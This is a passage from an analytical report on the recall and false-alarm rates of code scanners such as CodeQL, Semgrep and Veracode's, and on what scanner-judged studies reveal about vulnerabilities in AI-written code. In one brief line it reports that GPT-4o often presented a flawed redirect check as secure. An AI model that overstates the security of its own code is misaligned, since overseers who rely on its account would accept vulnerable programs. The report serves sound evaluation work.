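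The Java study used close equivalents of the first two rules. When any alarm in an affected method counted, the best Java scanner found 28% of the flaws, compared with 53% for the best C scanner. When the alarm also had to identify the right class of weakness, the figures were 17% and 30%. These Java figures predate the researchers' manual check, which lowered Horusec's total from 28 flaws to 21.

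The commercial C scanner flagged about 15% of all functions, so some of its hits could have been luck. Flagging the same share at random would catch about 15% of flaws that lie in a single function. The scanner's 53% is well above that, so its alarms were better than random guesses. The best combination of scanners found 70% under the same rule, but it flagged about twice as many functions.

Papers on new scanners rarely show how useful the scanners are on real code. In their survey of 246 analyzers, Hermann and colleagues found that 11.8% of the papers claimed to have discovered an exploitable vulnerability, and 18.3% reported a vulnerability that developers had confirmed or that had received a CVE number. These percentages are not detection rates, and researchers who made no such claim may not have checked. Some papers relied on artificial tests instead. Seventeen reused NIST's collection,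 which includes Juliet, and three reused the OWASP Benchmark.

### Commercial scanners, better rules and newer versions

Li and colleagues excluded 54 commercial scanners because of their cost and undisclosed rules, so their results may understate how well commercial scanners perform. Other studies only partly support this objection. In Lipp's study, the commercial scanner beat the free ones but still missed about half of the flaws or more. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several scanners on 102 real Java vulnerabilities, and Snyk, a commercial product, found fewer than CodeQL.

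Default rules are a more serious limitation. In Wang and colleagues' system, an AI agent reads a CVE's description and patch, then writes a CodeQL rule for that flaw. CodeQL's default rules found 20% of 130 real Java flaws, while the custom rules found 80%. Both sets ran on the same analysis engine, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that weak rules cause most of the misses.

However, the agent knew where each flaw was and how the developers had fixed it, which an overseer checking new code wouldn't know. Custom rules can still help find the same mistake elsewhere. Wang and colleagues used one to find two previously unknown bugs in other projects. Developers can also describe their project's functions to a scanner in advance. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that precise descriptions of this kind substantially improved detection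 by both scanners and AI-based detectors.

CVEs, like the existing Wireshark bugs in NIST's study, are flaws that the developers' own checks had already missed, so scanners could have higher recall on new code from a coding agent than they had in these studies.

The Java study tested scanner versions from 2022, and later tests of CodeQL show no clear improvement. The 2022 version of CodeQL found 7.9% of the flaws its rules were supposed to cover. Wang and colleagues' figure of 20% is for a version from July 2025. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) tested a later CodeQL version on 167 vulnerable program versions, but studied only the ten rules that raised the most false alarms. Those rules found 7 of the 81 known flaws they applied to (8.6%), including 5 of 52 path traversals. The three studies used different flaws and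 different definitions of a hit, which may explain both the rise to 20% and the fall to 8.6% without any change in CodeQL's performance.

The same ten rules raised 19,456 alarms unrelated to the known flaws. Sajadi and colleagues read 50 of the false reports of path traversal and found that in 24 of them the program had already checked or cleaned the path adequately. So the 2026 version of CodeQL still had trouble determining whether functions like `cleanPath` made a path safe.

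A larger test on C and C++ code followed CodeQL over several years. Tang, Zhang and Cai (*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, 2026) collected 20,000 program snapshots from 1,116 projects, 10,000 with a known vulnerability and 10,000 taken after a fix. They counted a snapshot as flagged if the scanner raised a security alarm anywhere in the files that the fix changed.

| Scanner and release | Flawed snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
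|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep 1.161 | 46.5% | 47.9% |

CodeQL's recall almost tripled between 2021 and 2026, but so did its alarms on fixed code. Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged flawed snapshots clearly more often than fixed ones, and the next release of Infer no longer did. For the other releases, an alarm or a clean result gave almost no information about whether the known flaw was still there. If 40% of snapshots had the flaw, one that passed the 2026 release of CodeQL would still have a 40% chance of being flawed.

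A snapshot taken after a fix shares nearly all its code with the flawed one, including any other flaws, so some of the alarms on fixed code may be correct. The test is also much harder than the OWASP Benchmark, where flawed and sound cases are separate programs. The results therefore don't prove that the scanners can't distinguish careful programmers from careless ones. But the test resembles what happens when an agent says it has repaired a vulnerability and the overseer uses a scanner to check.

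Tang and colleagues also examined the scanners' logs and found a parsing problem or a timeout in 79% of the Semgrep cases. Every scan still ended with a message that it had succeeded. An overseer who sees only that message and an empty list of alarms can't tell whether Semgrep analysed all the code.

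## Reported vulnerability rates for AI-written code when a scanner is the judge

Many of the best-known figures for how often AI writes insecure code are counts of scanner alarms, so they include the scanner's false alarms and leave out the flaws it misses. One of the earliest comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types, 89 scenarios in which it could easily write something insecure. Using the scanner CodeQL and some manual review, they judged about 40% of the resulting programs vulnerable. The 2021 version of Copilot is long obsolete, but later studies have kept the basic design, in which a model completes tasks that are easy to get wrong in insecure ways and a scanner checks the results.

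### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, which sells a code scanner, has repeated a test of this kind since July 2025. By early 2026 it had tested more than 150 models, according to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

The original report, reprinted in Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. The flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, the use of a weak encryption algorithm, and log injection, in which an outsider's text can forge or corrupt entries in a program's log.

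Each task is a single function with some code missing and a comment describing what the missing code should do. In one Python task, the function opens a database and returns some results, and the comment asks for the row of the users table that matches a given ID. The model can safely use a placeholder for the ID or unsafely paste the ID into the SQL command. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's scanner then checks the completed function for the flaw that the task was designed to test for, and the pass rate is the share of functions in which the scanner doesn't find that flaw.

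Veracode chose types of flaw for which it believes its scanner is very accurate, so it did not review the results by hand. Veracode gives no recall or false alarm rate for these tasks. The scanner follows data from one function to another, but ignores the order and conditions in which statements run. It could therefore raise a false alarm when a program checks a value before using it.

Veracode also did not test whether the code works. A model could pass a database task by leaving out the query, though Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found this extremely rare.

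| Edition | Headline pass rate | Encryption | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection | Average of the four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 86% | 80% | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% | 49% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% | 49% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 87% | 84% | 18% | 13% | 50% |

The July 2026 figures come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The October figures by type come from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026). The last column is a simple average of the four before it.

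### Why models fail nearly all the tasks of two types

In every edition, models passed at least 80% of the encryption and SQL injection tasks and fewer than 20% of the log injection and cross-site scripting tasks. Veracode's explanation is that a placeholder is always the right choice in a database query, wherever the data comes from, whereas text in a log or on a web page needs cleaning only if an outsider could have supplied it. Veracode acknowledges that its tasks give the model no way to find out whether an outsider could have. Models cleaned the text only occasionally, often because a variable had a name like "username".

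A programmer could clean all text as a precaution, but cleaning text twice can garble it. The low pass rates therefore measure what models do by default with text of unknown origin, not what a coding agent would do if it could read the rest of the project. Veracode predicted in 2025 that language models were unlikely ever to trace data through a whole application by themselves, but its tasks can't test that prediction because none of them includes an application.

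The headline figure also depends on which types of flaw Veracode included. Without the log injection tasks, the 2025 average across flaw types would have been 60% instead of 48%. Veracode left out a form of path traversal because a model can't know which file paths an application is supposed to allow. The tasks don't cover missing permission checks either, so the online shop's second flaw, the order page that any customer can open, would not affect a model's score.

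### Was there an improvement in autumn 2026?

Veracode (2026) reported in October that the average had reached 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, 73%.

The rise from 56% to 62% is hard to interpret because the two figures average different groups of models. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the July edition, describes the 56% as an average over four rounds of testing and more than 100 models. The 62% is the average of only the 18 models in the October round, which Vonk confirmed by adding up their scores. Some of the increase may therefore come from comparing new models with a group that includes much older ones. Between July and October, results for the four types of flaw improved by only about one percentage point on average, mostly because of cross-site scripting.

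Vonk also noticed that the October headline is much higher than the averages by type (50%) and by language (53%). Earlier editions have the same problem. In July, models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so no mixture of the two can average the headline 56%. The figures must come from different sets of models or use different weights, but Veracode doesn't explain which in its announcements. Leaving out code that failed to compile could produce such a gap, but the gap has not narrowed even though nearly all the code now compiles.

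Veracode described the 73% as breaking a previous high of 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in its October 2025 update. The test has 80 tasks, so each task is worth 1.25 points, which is more than the difference between 72% and 73%. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points. The test can separate a model that scores 73% from one that scores 50%, but it can't reliably rank models a few points apart.

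Veracode also has a commercial interest in the results. The July press release recommends several of its products, and according to Vonk, the October post concluded that a mid-range model with Veracode's scanner was better than a top model without a scanner. If the same scanner is also used to judge the code, any code that a developer revises until the scanner stops flagging it will pass by definition.

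### Much lower rates on other code

Other studies have scanned code that wasn't selected for its security risks, and found far fewer problems. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub projects in February 2024 for files with comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They ran CodeQL on 7,703 of these files, most attributed to ChatGPT. It reported at least one flaw with a CWE number in 12.1% of the files.

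The sample includes only published code whose developers credited an AI tool in a comment, and they may have corrected the code before publishing it. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything from the comment onwards as AI-written, so the sample probably includes some human-written code. They also collected individual files instead of whole projects, which would make it harder for CodeQL to recognise data from elsewhere in the program.

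*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) used the scanner SonarQube to examine five models' solutions to 4,442 Java programming tasks. SonarQube reported between 67 and 141 vulnerabilities per model, so it reported one in at most about 3% of any model's solutions. In Veracode's 2025 report, by contrast, models failed about 71% of the Java tasks. Most of this difference probably comes from the tasks, since each of Veracode's offers an opportunity to write a particular flaw and an ordinary programming exercise may offer none. But SonarQube also misses many vulnerabilities; in the Java study by Li and colleagues, it found only 9 of the 165 real ones under the strictest rule.

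The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most reported vulnerabilities of the five models, 141, but it also wrote the most code, so it had the fewest per thousand lines (0.38). OpenCoder-8B had the fewest in total but 0.56 per thousand lines. An overseer who wants to know the risk of accepting a finished task needs the rate per task, because the rate per line makes a model look safer if it writes more lines with the same number of flaws.

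Comparisons between languages also vary from study to study. In Veracode's tests, Python had the highest pass rate of the four languages, slightly ahead of JavaScript. On GitHub, CodeQL flagged 16% to 19% of the Python files, depending on the AI tool, but only about 9% of the JavaScript files. People use the two languages for different kinds of programs, and CodeQL has different rules for each, so neither result shows that models write one language more securely than the other.

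### What a scanner-made rate measures

The rate that these studies report is the share of programs that the scanner flags. With base rate p, recall r and false alarm rate f, as before, it is

apparent rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Missed flaws lower the reported vulnerability rate, and false alarms raise it. A scanner with 50% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would report a rate of 10% for a model that never wrote a flaw and 50% for a model that wrote only flawed programs. It would overstate true rates below about 17% and understate higher ones, so a study that used it would understate the difference between careful and careless models.

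If the scanner has the same recall and false alarm rate on two models' code, the difference between their apparent rates is r − f times the true difference, here 40% of it. The ranking is still correct as long as r is greater than f. But if the scanner's errors depend on the model, the ranking can be wrong. Here is an example with three imaginary models:

| Model | Truly flawed | Scanner's recall | False alarm rate | Apparent rate |
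|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 75% | 10% | 36% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 75% | 30% | 39% |

Model A mostly writes injection flaws, which the scanner is good at finding. Model B often omits permission checks, and the scanner usually misses the omission. Model C cleans its input properly but uses its own functions, which the scanner doesn't recognise, so it flags safe code as vulnerable. C's code is the safest and B's the most dangerous, but the scanner ranks the three models in reverse.

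The formula also shows that very different true rates could produce the GitHub figure. If CodeQL had a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10% on those files, an apparent rate of 12.1% would mean that about 5% were flawed. If it raised no false alarms but had a recall of 20%, as its default rules did on the real Java flaws tested by Wang and colleagues, the true figure would be about 60%. On the C and C++ snapshots collected by Tang and colleagues, the 2026 release of CodeQL flagged flawed and fixed code at the same rate, about 21%, so a scanner with those error rates would report about 21% whatever the true rate was.

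To correct an apparent rate, researchers need to measure r and f on the same kind of code, for instance by comparing a scanner's results with human labels, as one study did for 1,080 AI-written programs. Veracode's scanner may well make fewer mistakes on short functions with one expected flaw than CodeQL makes on real projects, but independent labels would still help explain its log injection results. The pass rate there stays at 12% or 13% as models change, which could mean that models hardly ever clean the text, as Veracode believes, or that the scanner misses some of the ways they do it. Reading a few dozen of the failed functions could show which explanation is right.

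### Requiring the code to work as well

A study funded by Checkmarx, another company that sells application security tools, used a stricter standard. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) on 200 tasks (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

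The tasks came from two benchmarks that measure security in different ways. CyberSecEval, which Meta first released in 2023, uses short pieces of code and was designed for a scanner to check them for insecure patterns. SusVibes asks for changes to real open-source projects with a history of vulnerabilities, and was designed to check the results with security tests that run the code. The combined figure therefore probably mixes scanner verdicts with test results, and is not a second measurement of the rate Veracode reports.

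GPT-5.5 appears in both studies. Veracode reported a 68% pass rate for it in July 2026, while no model in Kabanov's study scored above 36% without extra security steps. Kabanov's study also required the code to work, but that explains only part of the difference. At most 17% of any model's answers failed to work, so even if none of those contained the intended flaw, at most 53% of GPT-5.5's answers could have been free of it. The rest of the difference must come from the tasks, the instructions and the method of judging.

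Instructions can have a large effect, but according to Lagonsin, a simple request to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks in real projects. When Kabanov had the models first write a threat model (a list of ways someone might attack the program), the share of answers that both worked and were secure rose to 43–49%. A separate security review after the code was written raised it to 47–56%, and the extra steps took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In some cases, a model's plan included the right defence but its code did not.

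Veracode, by contrast, tests models without such steps and without the tools a coding agent would have, so its pass rate measures how secure a model's code is by default. An organisation whose agents plan, review and scan their work could have a much lower rate of flaws, or a higher one if its tasks are harder.

### Why scanner-judged studies are still useful

A scanner can check far more code than people could review. Eighty tasks for each of 150 models come to 12,000 programs, and a scanner can check them all by the same rules. Labelling 165 real vulnerabilities took Li and colleagues more than 16 person-months. Veracode can also repeat its test within weeks of a new model's release, while a study that relies on expert review may describe models that nobody uses any more by the time it is published.

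Repeated tests are better at showing changes than at measuring the true rate of flaws. If the tasks and the scanner stay the same, many of the scanner's mistakes recur in each round and largely cancel out when the rounds are compared. Veracode's spring 2026 update reports that the share of code with correct syntax had risen from about 50% to 95% since 2023, while the security pass rate had hardly moved. A fixed level of scanner error would not explain why one improved and the other didn't. The results by type of flaw are useful for the same reason. They show that models had long used placeholders in most SQL queries but still rarely cleaned text before logging it.

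Vulnerability rates from different years are comparable only if the scanner stays the same. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the 2026 release of CodeQL raised almost three times as many alarms as the 2021 release on the same flawed and fixed snapshots. A researcher who used the current release each year could mistake that increase for a decline in the security of AI-written code. Researchers could separate the two effects with little extra work by keeping the old programs and rescanning them with each new release.

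## Two scanners compared with human review of 1,080 AI-written programs

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares the results of CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers' labels for 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

### How the reviewers labelled the programs

The programs came from an earlier experiment, *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether different prompts made OpenAI models write safer code. The models were given short programming tasks, each likely to provoke one type of weakness. In one of the most effective methods, GPT-4o wrote a program, criticised its security and then revised it. Firouzi and Ghafari used programs revised in this way, keeping the 108 tasks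 whose target weakness is in the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous types. Each task had ten answers.

A doctoral student and a master's student checked the programs only for the target weakness. One read all 1,080 programs, and the other read 108, one chosen at random from each task. They discussed their disagreements, and a faculty expert settled any that remained.

The reviewers' agreement was 0.94 on a measure called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

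κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of programs on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same totals of "flawed" and "sound" labels but assigned them at random. If both call 39% of the programs flawed, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.39² + 0.61²). A kappa of 0.94 then means that they agreed on about 97%, or all but three of the 108 programs. Only one reviewer labeled the other 972 programs, but such high agreement suggests that most of those labels are right.

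### A nearly correct total from many wrong verdicts

The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL passed 80%, so Semgrep looks almost perfect on totals alone. The recall and precision figures in the table come from Firouzi and Ghafari. The other columns are calculated from those figures and the 39% of programs judged flawed, so the counts are approximate.

| | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate | Flawed programs missed (of 421) | Sound programs flagged (of 659) |
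|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 11% | 278 | 71 |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 32% | 194 | 210 |
| Flagged by both | 30% | 76% | 6% | 295 | 40 |

Semgrep missed 194 flawed programs and flagged 210 sound ones. Although it was wrong about 404 programs, its count of flawed programs was nearly right because the two kinds of error almost cancelled out. CodeQL missed far more flawed programs than it wrongly flagged, so its count was too low.

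Semgrep's false alarms and misses cancelled out only because of the share of programs that were flawed. With the same recall and false alarm rate, it would flag the right number of programs only if about 41% were flawed. It would flag 34% of programs if 10% were flawed, and 47% if 70% were flawed.

Going by the table, Semgrep classified about 63% of the programs correctly and CodeQL about 68%. A tool that passed every program would have been correct on about 61%. The kappa between each scanner and the human labels is also low, at about 0.22 for Semgrep and 0.26 for CodeQL.

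The paper's text gives different agreement rates, 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, which are inconsistent with its recall and precision figures. If the text is right and the table is wrong, CodeQL's recall was only about 26% and its precision about 50%. Both versions show frequent errors, but the more accurate scanner differs between them.

### The risk that remains after a clean scan

Of all the programs in this collection, 39% were flawed. Of the 866 that CodeQL passed, 278 (32%) were flawed, as were 194 (30%) of the 643 that Semgrep passed. If the agreement rates in the paper's text are correct instead, these shares are about 36% for CodeQL and 28% for Semgrep.

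The difference between 32% and 30% is too small to show that Semgrep's clean results are safer. The ten answers to each task tend to resemble each other, so the 1,080 programs provide less evidence than 1,080 independent ones would. If the ten answers to each task were always alike, each residual risk would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

An overseer could also run both scanners. The published figures imply the following results:

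| Scanner results | Programs | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Both raised an alarm | 166 | 76% |
| Only one raised an alarm | 319 | 37% |
| Neither raised an alarm | 595 | 30% |

A program that passed both scanners was about as likely to be flawed as one that passed Semgrep alone. An alarm from both scanners was strong evidence of a flaw, but an alarm from only one was almost useless. Programs flagged by only one scanner were flawed 37% of the time, slightly less often than the collection as a whole. An overseer who acted only when both scanners raised an alarm would miss 70% of the flawed programs.

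These error rates would also hide most of the difference between two models in how often they write flawed programs. Recall minus the false alarm rate is about 0.23 for CodeQL and 0.22 for Semgrep. If the true difference were 20 percentage points, either scanner would therefore show a gap of only four or five points.

Using the measured rates to correct other studies is risky. CodeQL flagged 12.1% of the GitHub files collected by Schreiber and Tippe, and correcting that figure with the measured rates would give an estimate of about 6% of files being insecure. But if the false alarm rate on those files were 12.1% instead of 11%, the estimate would drop to zero.

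### Which alarms counted

Firouzi and Ghafari appear to have counted any alarm as a hit, even one that did not name the target weakness. Their 2026 figures imply that both scanners flagged 166 of the 1,080 programs, which is too many for a stricter rule. When Bruni and colleagues earlier ran CodeQL and Semgrep on the 2,020 revised programs in their larger collection, both scanners named the target weakness, or a closely related one, in at most 53 (2.6%).

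If so, some of the hits were probably lucky. Even if all 53 programs were among the 1,080 and truly flawed, the two scanners together would have identified the right weakness in at most 13% of the flawed programs, compared with the reported 30%.

Some of the false alarms may also be correct. Firouzi and Ghafari say that the scanners often reported weaknesses other than the target and that nobody checked whether those reports were right. A program labelled secure could therefore contain a different flaw that a scanner correctly found. Counting such flaws would raise both the scanners' precision and the share of flawed programs, which would then be above 39%.

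Scanner-based measures of improvement can also be misleading. By Bruni and colleagues' strict measure, self-criticism cut GPT-4o's rate of vulnerable programs from 7.4% to 2.6%, but human reviewers found the target weakness in 39% of the revised programs they read. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, and Bruni and colleagues warn that their measure is suitable only for comparing prompts. Self-criticism may well have helped, but many more flaws remained than a 2.6% rate would indicate.

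One revised program is meant to limit redirects to a trusted site. It compares the address with a text pattern but never separately checks the host name, which determines the site the browser opens. An attacker could therefore use a link to the trusted site to send visitors elsewhere. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, and neither scanner flagged it. When the researchers mentioned the type of risk, the model found and fixed the remaining problems. As with `cleanPath` in the Java study, the code contained an inadequate check.

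GPT-4o's criticisms were more useful when they were specific. When it named a particular function, line or weakness, 64% of the revised programs were secure, compared with 56% when it gave general advice such as to clean all input. The tasks may explain part of this difference, since a model may be better able to give specific criticism about weaknesses it can already avoid.

### How far the results apply

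The study covers one model, one language and two scanners. The tasks were chosen to provoke weaknesses, so the 39% does not estimate how often GPT-4o writes insecure code in ordinary work. The programs were also short. A scanner might do worse on a large project, where data passes through many files, or better if it could analyze how the rest of the project checks input.

GPT-4o is much older than the models coding agents use now, which may make different mistakes. However, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), a November study of newer models, also found that scanner alarms were barely better than chance at identifying insecure code.

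### How other studies combine scanners and reviewers

Firouzi and Ghafari also surveyed nine studies of secure code generation published in leading software engineering journals and conferences in 2025. Eight used scanners to evaluate the code, and only four of those included any manual inspection. The studies that used both methods rarely reported how often the human and scanner verdicts differed.

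Even when people check the scanners' results, the reported rate of vulnerable code depends on how they use what they find. According to the survey, Tony and colleagues reviewed the alarms from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false ones, so code whose flaws both scanners missed still counted as secure. Gong and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if a reviewer or either scanner flagged it, which keeps all the false alarms.

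The two rules give very different vulnerability rates for the 1,080 programs, which were scanned with CodeQL and Semgrep. Discarding the scanners' false alarms would give a rate of 23%, while counting a program as vulnerable if any reviewer or scanner flagged it would give 61%. The reviewers' own figure was 39%. Both rules include human review, so knowing that researchers "manually checked" the results is not enough to interpret a rate.

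Researchers still used scanners to judge whether code was secure in 2026. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed small parts of language models to make their code safer, and counted a program as secure if CodeQL classified it as secure. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL covered only some of the weaknesses under study, so the researchers also used GPT-4o to look for them. A second detector can fill such gaps, but it also makes errors, which would have to be measured against human labels.

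The results also depend on the choice of scanner. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a comparison of CodeQL with Amazon's CodeGuru on AI-written code. CodeGuru reported 11 of the CWE Top 25 types and CodeQL reported four. A manual check also found false alarms among the weaknesses CodeQL reported most often.

### Checks of alarms alone

In *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, Cankurt (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 89 programming tasks each and ran five scanners on the 534 programs. After merging duplicates, Cankurt reviewed 1,173 alarms and confirmed 175 (15%) as real flaws. These flaws appeared in 134 programs (25%).

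The 15% cannot be compared directly with the precision of 52% to 67% in the study of GPT-4o, because Cankurt counted alarms and Firouzi and Ghafari counted programs. If a flawed program drew one correct alarm and nine false ones, Cankurt's method would give a precision of 10%, while Firouzi and Ghafari's would count the program as correctly flagged. Cankurt also treated borderline cases as false alarms, which lowers the share of alarms confirmed as correct.

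The 25% is best read as a lower bound on the share of flawed programs, if Cankurt's judgements were right, because nobody looked for flaws in the code that the scanners did not flag. If the five scanners together caught 58% of flawed programs, as CodeQL and Semgrep did on the GPT-4o programs, the true share would be about 43%. This figure is only an illustration, because the tasks, models and scanners were different.

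Cankurt found that 78% of the confirmed flaws were each flagged by only one scanner. This is compatible with the low value of lone alarms in the GPT-4o study, because a second scanner can find additional real flaws while adding even more false alarms. Some of the lack of overlap was unavoidable, since three of the five scanners supported only one of the study's two languages, Python and JavaScript.

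This is weaker evidence than the GPT-4o study. Cankurt, who runs a site that reviews security tools, reports no second reviewer or agreement rate. Cankurt's *AI-Generated Code Security* also gives different totals for what appears to be the same study: 522 programs, 25.7% with a confirmed flaw, and about 60% of flaws found by only one scanner. Dropping two tasks would explain the first two differences, but not the change from 78% to 60%. Cankurt did publish the programs, scanner output and classifications, so others can check them.

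Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, studied code from real ChatGPT conversations instead of set tasks. They ran four scanners on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code in DevGPT, a public collection of conversations shared by developers. The scanners raised 959 alarms. Flawfinder raised 679 of these, mostly at its lowest severity level. The researchers selected 114 files with 141 alarms for review. One researcher examined them, the other two checked the findings, and together they confirmed 56 flaws in 48 files.

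Reviewers confirmed a flaw in 48 files, or 42% of those they reviewed. This figure can't be taken as the scanners' precision on the whole collection, because the selection favoured files in which several scanners had flagged the same line and usually included only one file per conversation. The 48 files make up 2% of the collection, but the true share of flawed files could be higher, since nobody reviewed the files without alarms. Of the 56 flaws, 25 were in code that users had supplied, so fewer than a third of the reviewed files can have contained a confirmed flaw written by ChatGPT.

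The false alarms had familiar causes. For example, some scanners flagged a program that checked the size of data before copying it, because the check and the copy were on different lines. Many of the files were incomplete or would not compile, so the reviewers had trouble telling what the rest of the program did. In *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, an article about the project, the researchers describe this manual review as the project's main bottleneck.

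### Flaws in programs that the scanners passed

For a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) examined small but complete web services. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote five versions of five services, such as a payment system and a document store with different rights for different users. The prompts didn't mention security. Bandit and Semgrep raised alarms in 61 of the 75 programs, and Khan judged 34% of the alarms false. Most of the 107 remaining alarms were about network settings or passwords written into the code.

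Khan then read the code of 30 programs and attacked them by hand. For each task, these were the three programs with the fewest problems in the scans and automated run-time tests, and the three with the most. The following counts come from Khan's list of the 30 programs:

| Scanner alarms left after review | Programs | Judged vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| At least one | 16 | 14 (88%) |

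A clean scan was therefore some evidence of safety, but more than half of the programs without a confirmed alarm were still vulnerable. The percentages don't apply to all 75 programs, because Khan chose extreme cases. The sample is also small, and one person made all the judgements. But unlike the reviews of alarms alone, this one included programs that the scanners hadn't flagged.

All three versions of the document store with no confirmed scanner alarms turned out to be vulnerable. GPT-5.2 had written all of them. In two, anyone creating an account could choose their own role, including administrator. The flaw is visible in a simplified version of the code that defines what a new user may submit:

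```
class UserCreate(BaseModel):
    username: str
    password: str
    role: UserRole
```

The program checks that each field has the right type, so `role` must be one of the permitted roles, but it doesn't check whether the person is entitled to that role. The definition would be safe if only administrators could create accounts, so a scanner can't detect the flaw without information about who can create them.

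The third version did check users' credentials, but only after reading the whole request into memory, so someone without valid credentials could crash the service with a very large request. Other programs in the sample had similar problems with the sequence of operations. A payment service written by GPT-5.2 checked whether an order had already been paid but did not lock the order during the check, so two simultaneous payments could both go through.

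The document store accounted for 52 of the 107 scanner alarms that Khan confirmed, more than any other task. Of those 52, more than three quarters concerned passwords or other credentials written into the code. These are real flaws, but fixing them would not stop a new user from becoming an administrator.

The list of results doesn't support Khan's claim that several programs with no problems in either the scans or the automated run-time tests failed when attacked by hand. Only two programs in the list had no problems in either, and Khan judged both secure. The eight vulnerable programs without confirmed scanner alarms had all shown at least one problem in the run-time tests.

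## Programs that pass the scan and fail when attacked or tested

Khan found flaws in more than half of the programs that had no confirmed alarms, but one person can attack only a few dozen programs by hand. Two studies from autumn 2026 automated the testing. In one, an AI model attacked programs that two scanners had passed. In the other, researchers ran security tests on tens of thousands of AI-written programs and checked how often scanners had raised an alarm on those that failed.

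### Attacks on 654 programs that scanned clean

*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python programs from three public datasets. A program counted as flagged if either scanner raised any alarm, however minor. The scanners flagged 701 programs and passed the other 654.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, then looked for flaws in the 654 clean programs. It had to read the official CWE definition of each type of weakness before reporting it. The researchers ran the model five times on each program and kept a suspected flaw only if at least three runs reported it. This left 394 suspected flaws in 235 programs.

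The same model, with different instructions and tools, then tried to exploit each suspected flaw. It wrote attack code, ran it in an isolated container with no network access, and judged from the results whether the attack had worked. For a path traversal attack to count, for example, the program had to open a file outside its intended folder. A crash didn't count unless crashing was itself the flaw. The model made five attempts on each flaw, and the researchers treated the flaw as confirmed if at least three succeeded.

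| Verdict | Suspected flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 | 30% |
| Partly confirmed | 20 | 5% |
| Not triggered | 208 | 53% |
| Inconclusive | 46 | 12% |

The 120 confirmed flaws were in 83 programs, or 12.7% of those that had passed the scan. Adding the partly confirmed flaws brings the total to 95 programs, or 14.5%.

Pourleyli and colleagues recommend this kind of checking only for selected code because it is slow and expensive. The scanners took 77 seconds to check all 1,355 programs. The model took almost 29 hours and used 96 million tokens (the units of text that language models process), or about 147,000 for each clean program.

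### The flaws that the scanners missed

The most common confirmed flaw, with 27 cases, was CWE-400, which lets an attacker use up a program's memory or processor time. Another 29 cases, split between CWE-338 and CWE-330, involved random numbers that an attacker might be able to predict.

Some types of weakness did not appear in either scanner's alarms for any of the 1,355 programs. These are the five that the attacks confirmed most often:

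| Weakness | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| CWE-338, a random number generator that is too weak for security | 15 |
| CWE-916, a password hash that is too quick to compute | 9 |
| CWE-73, a file name or path that an outsider can control | 6 |
| CWE-770, no limit on the resources a user can take up | 6 |
| CWE-862, missing authorization | 6 |

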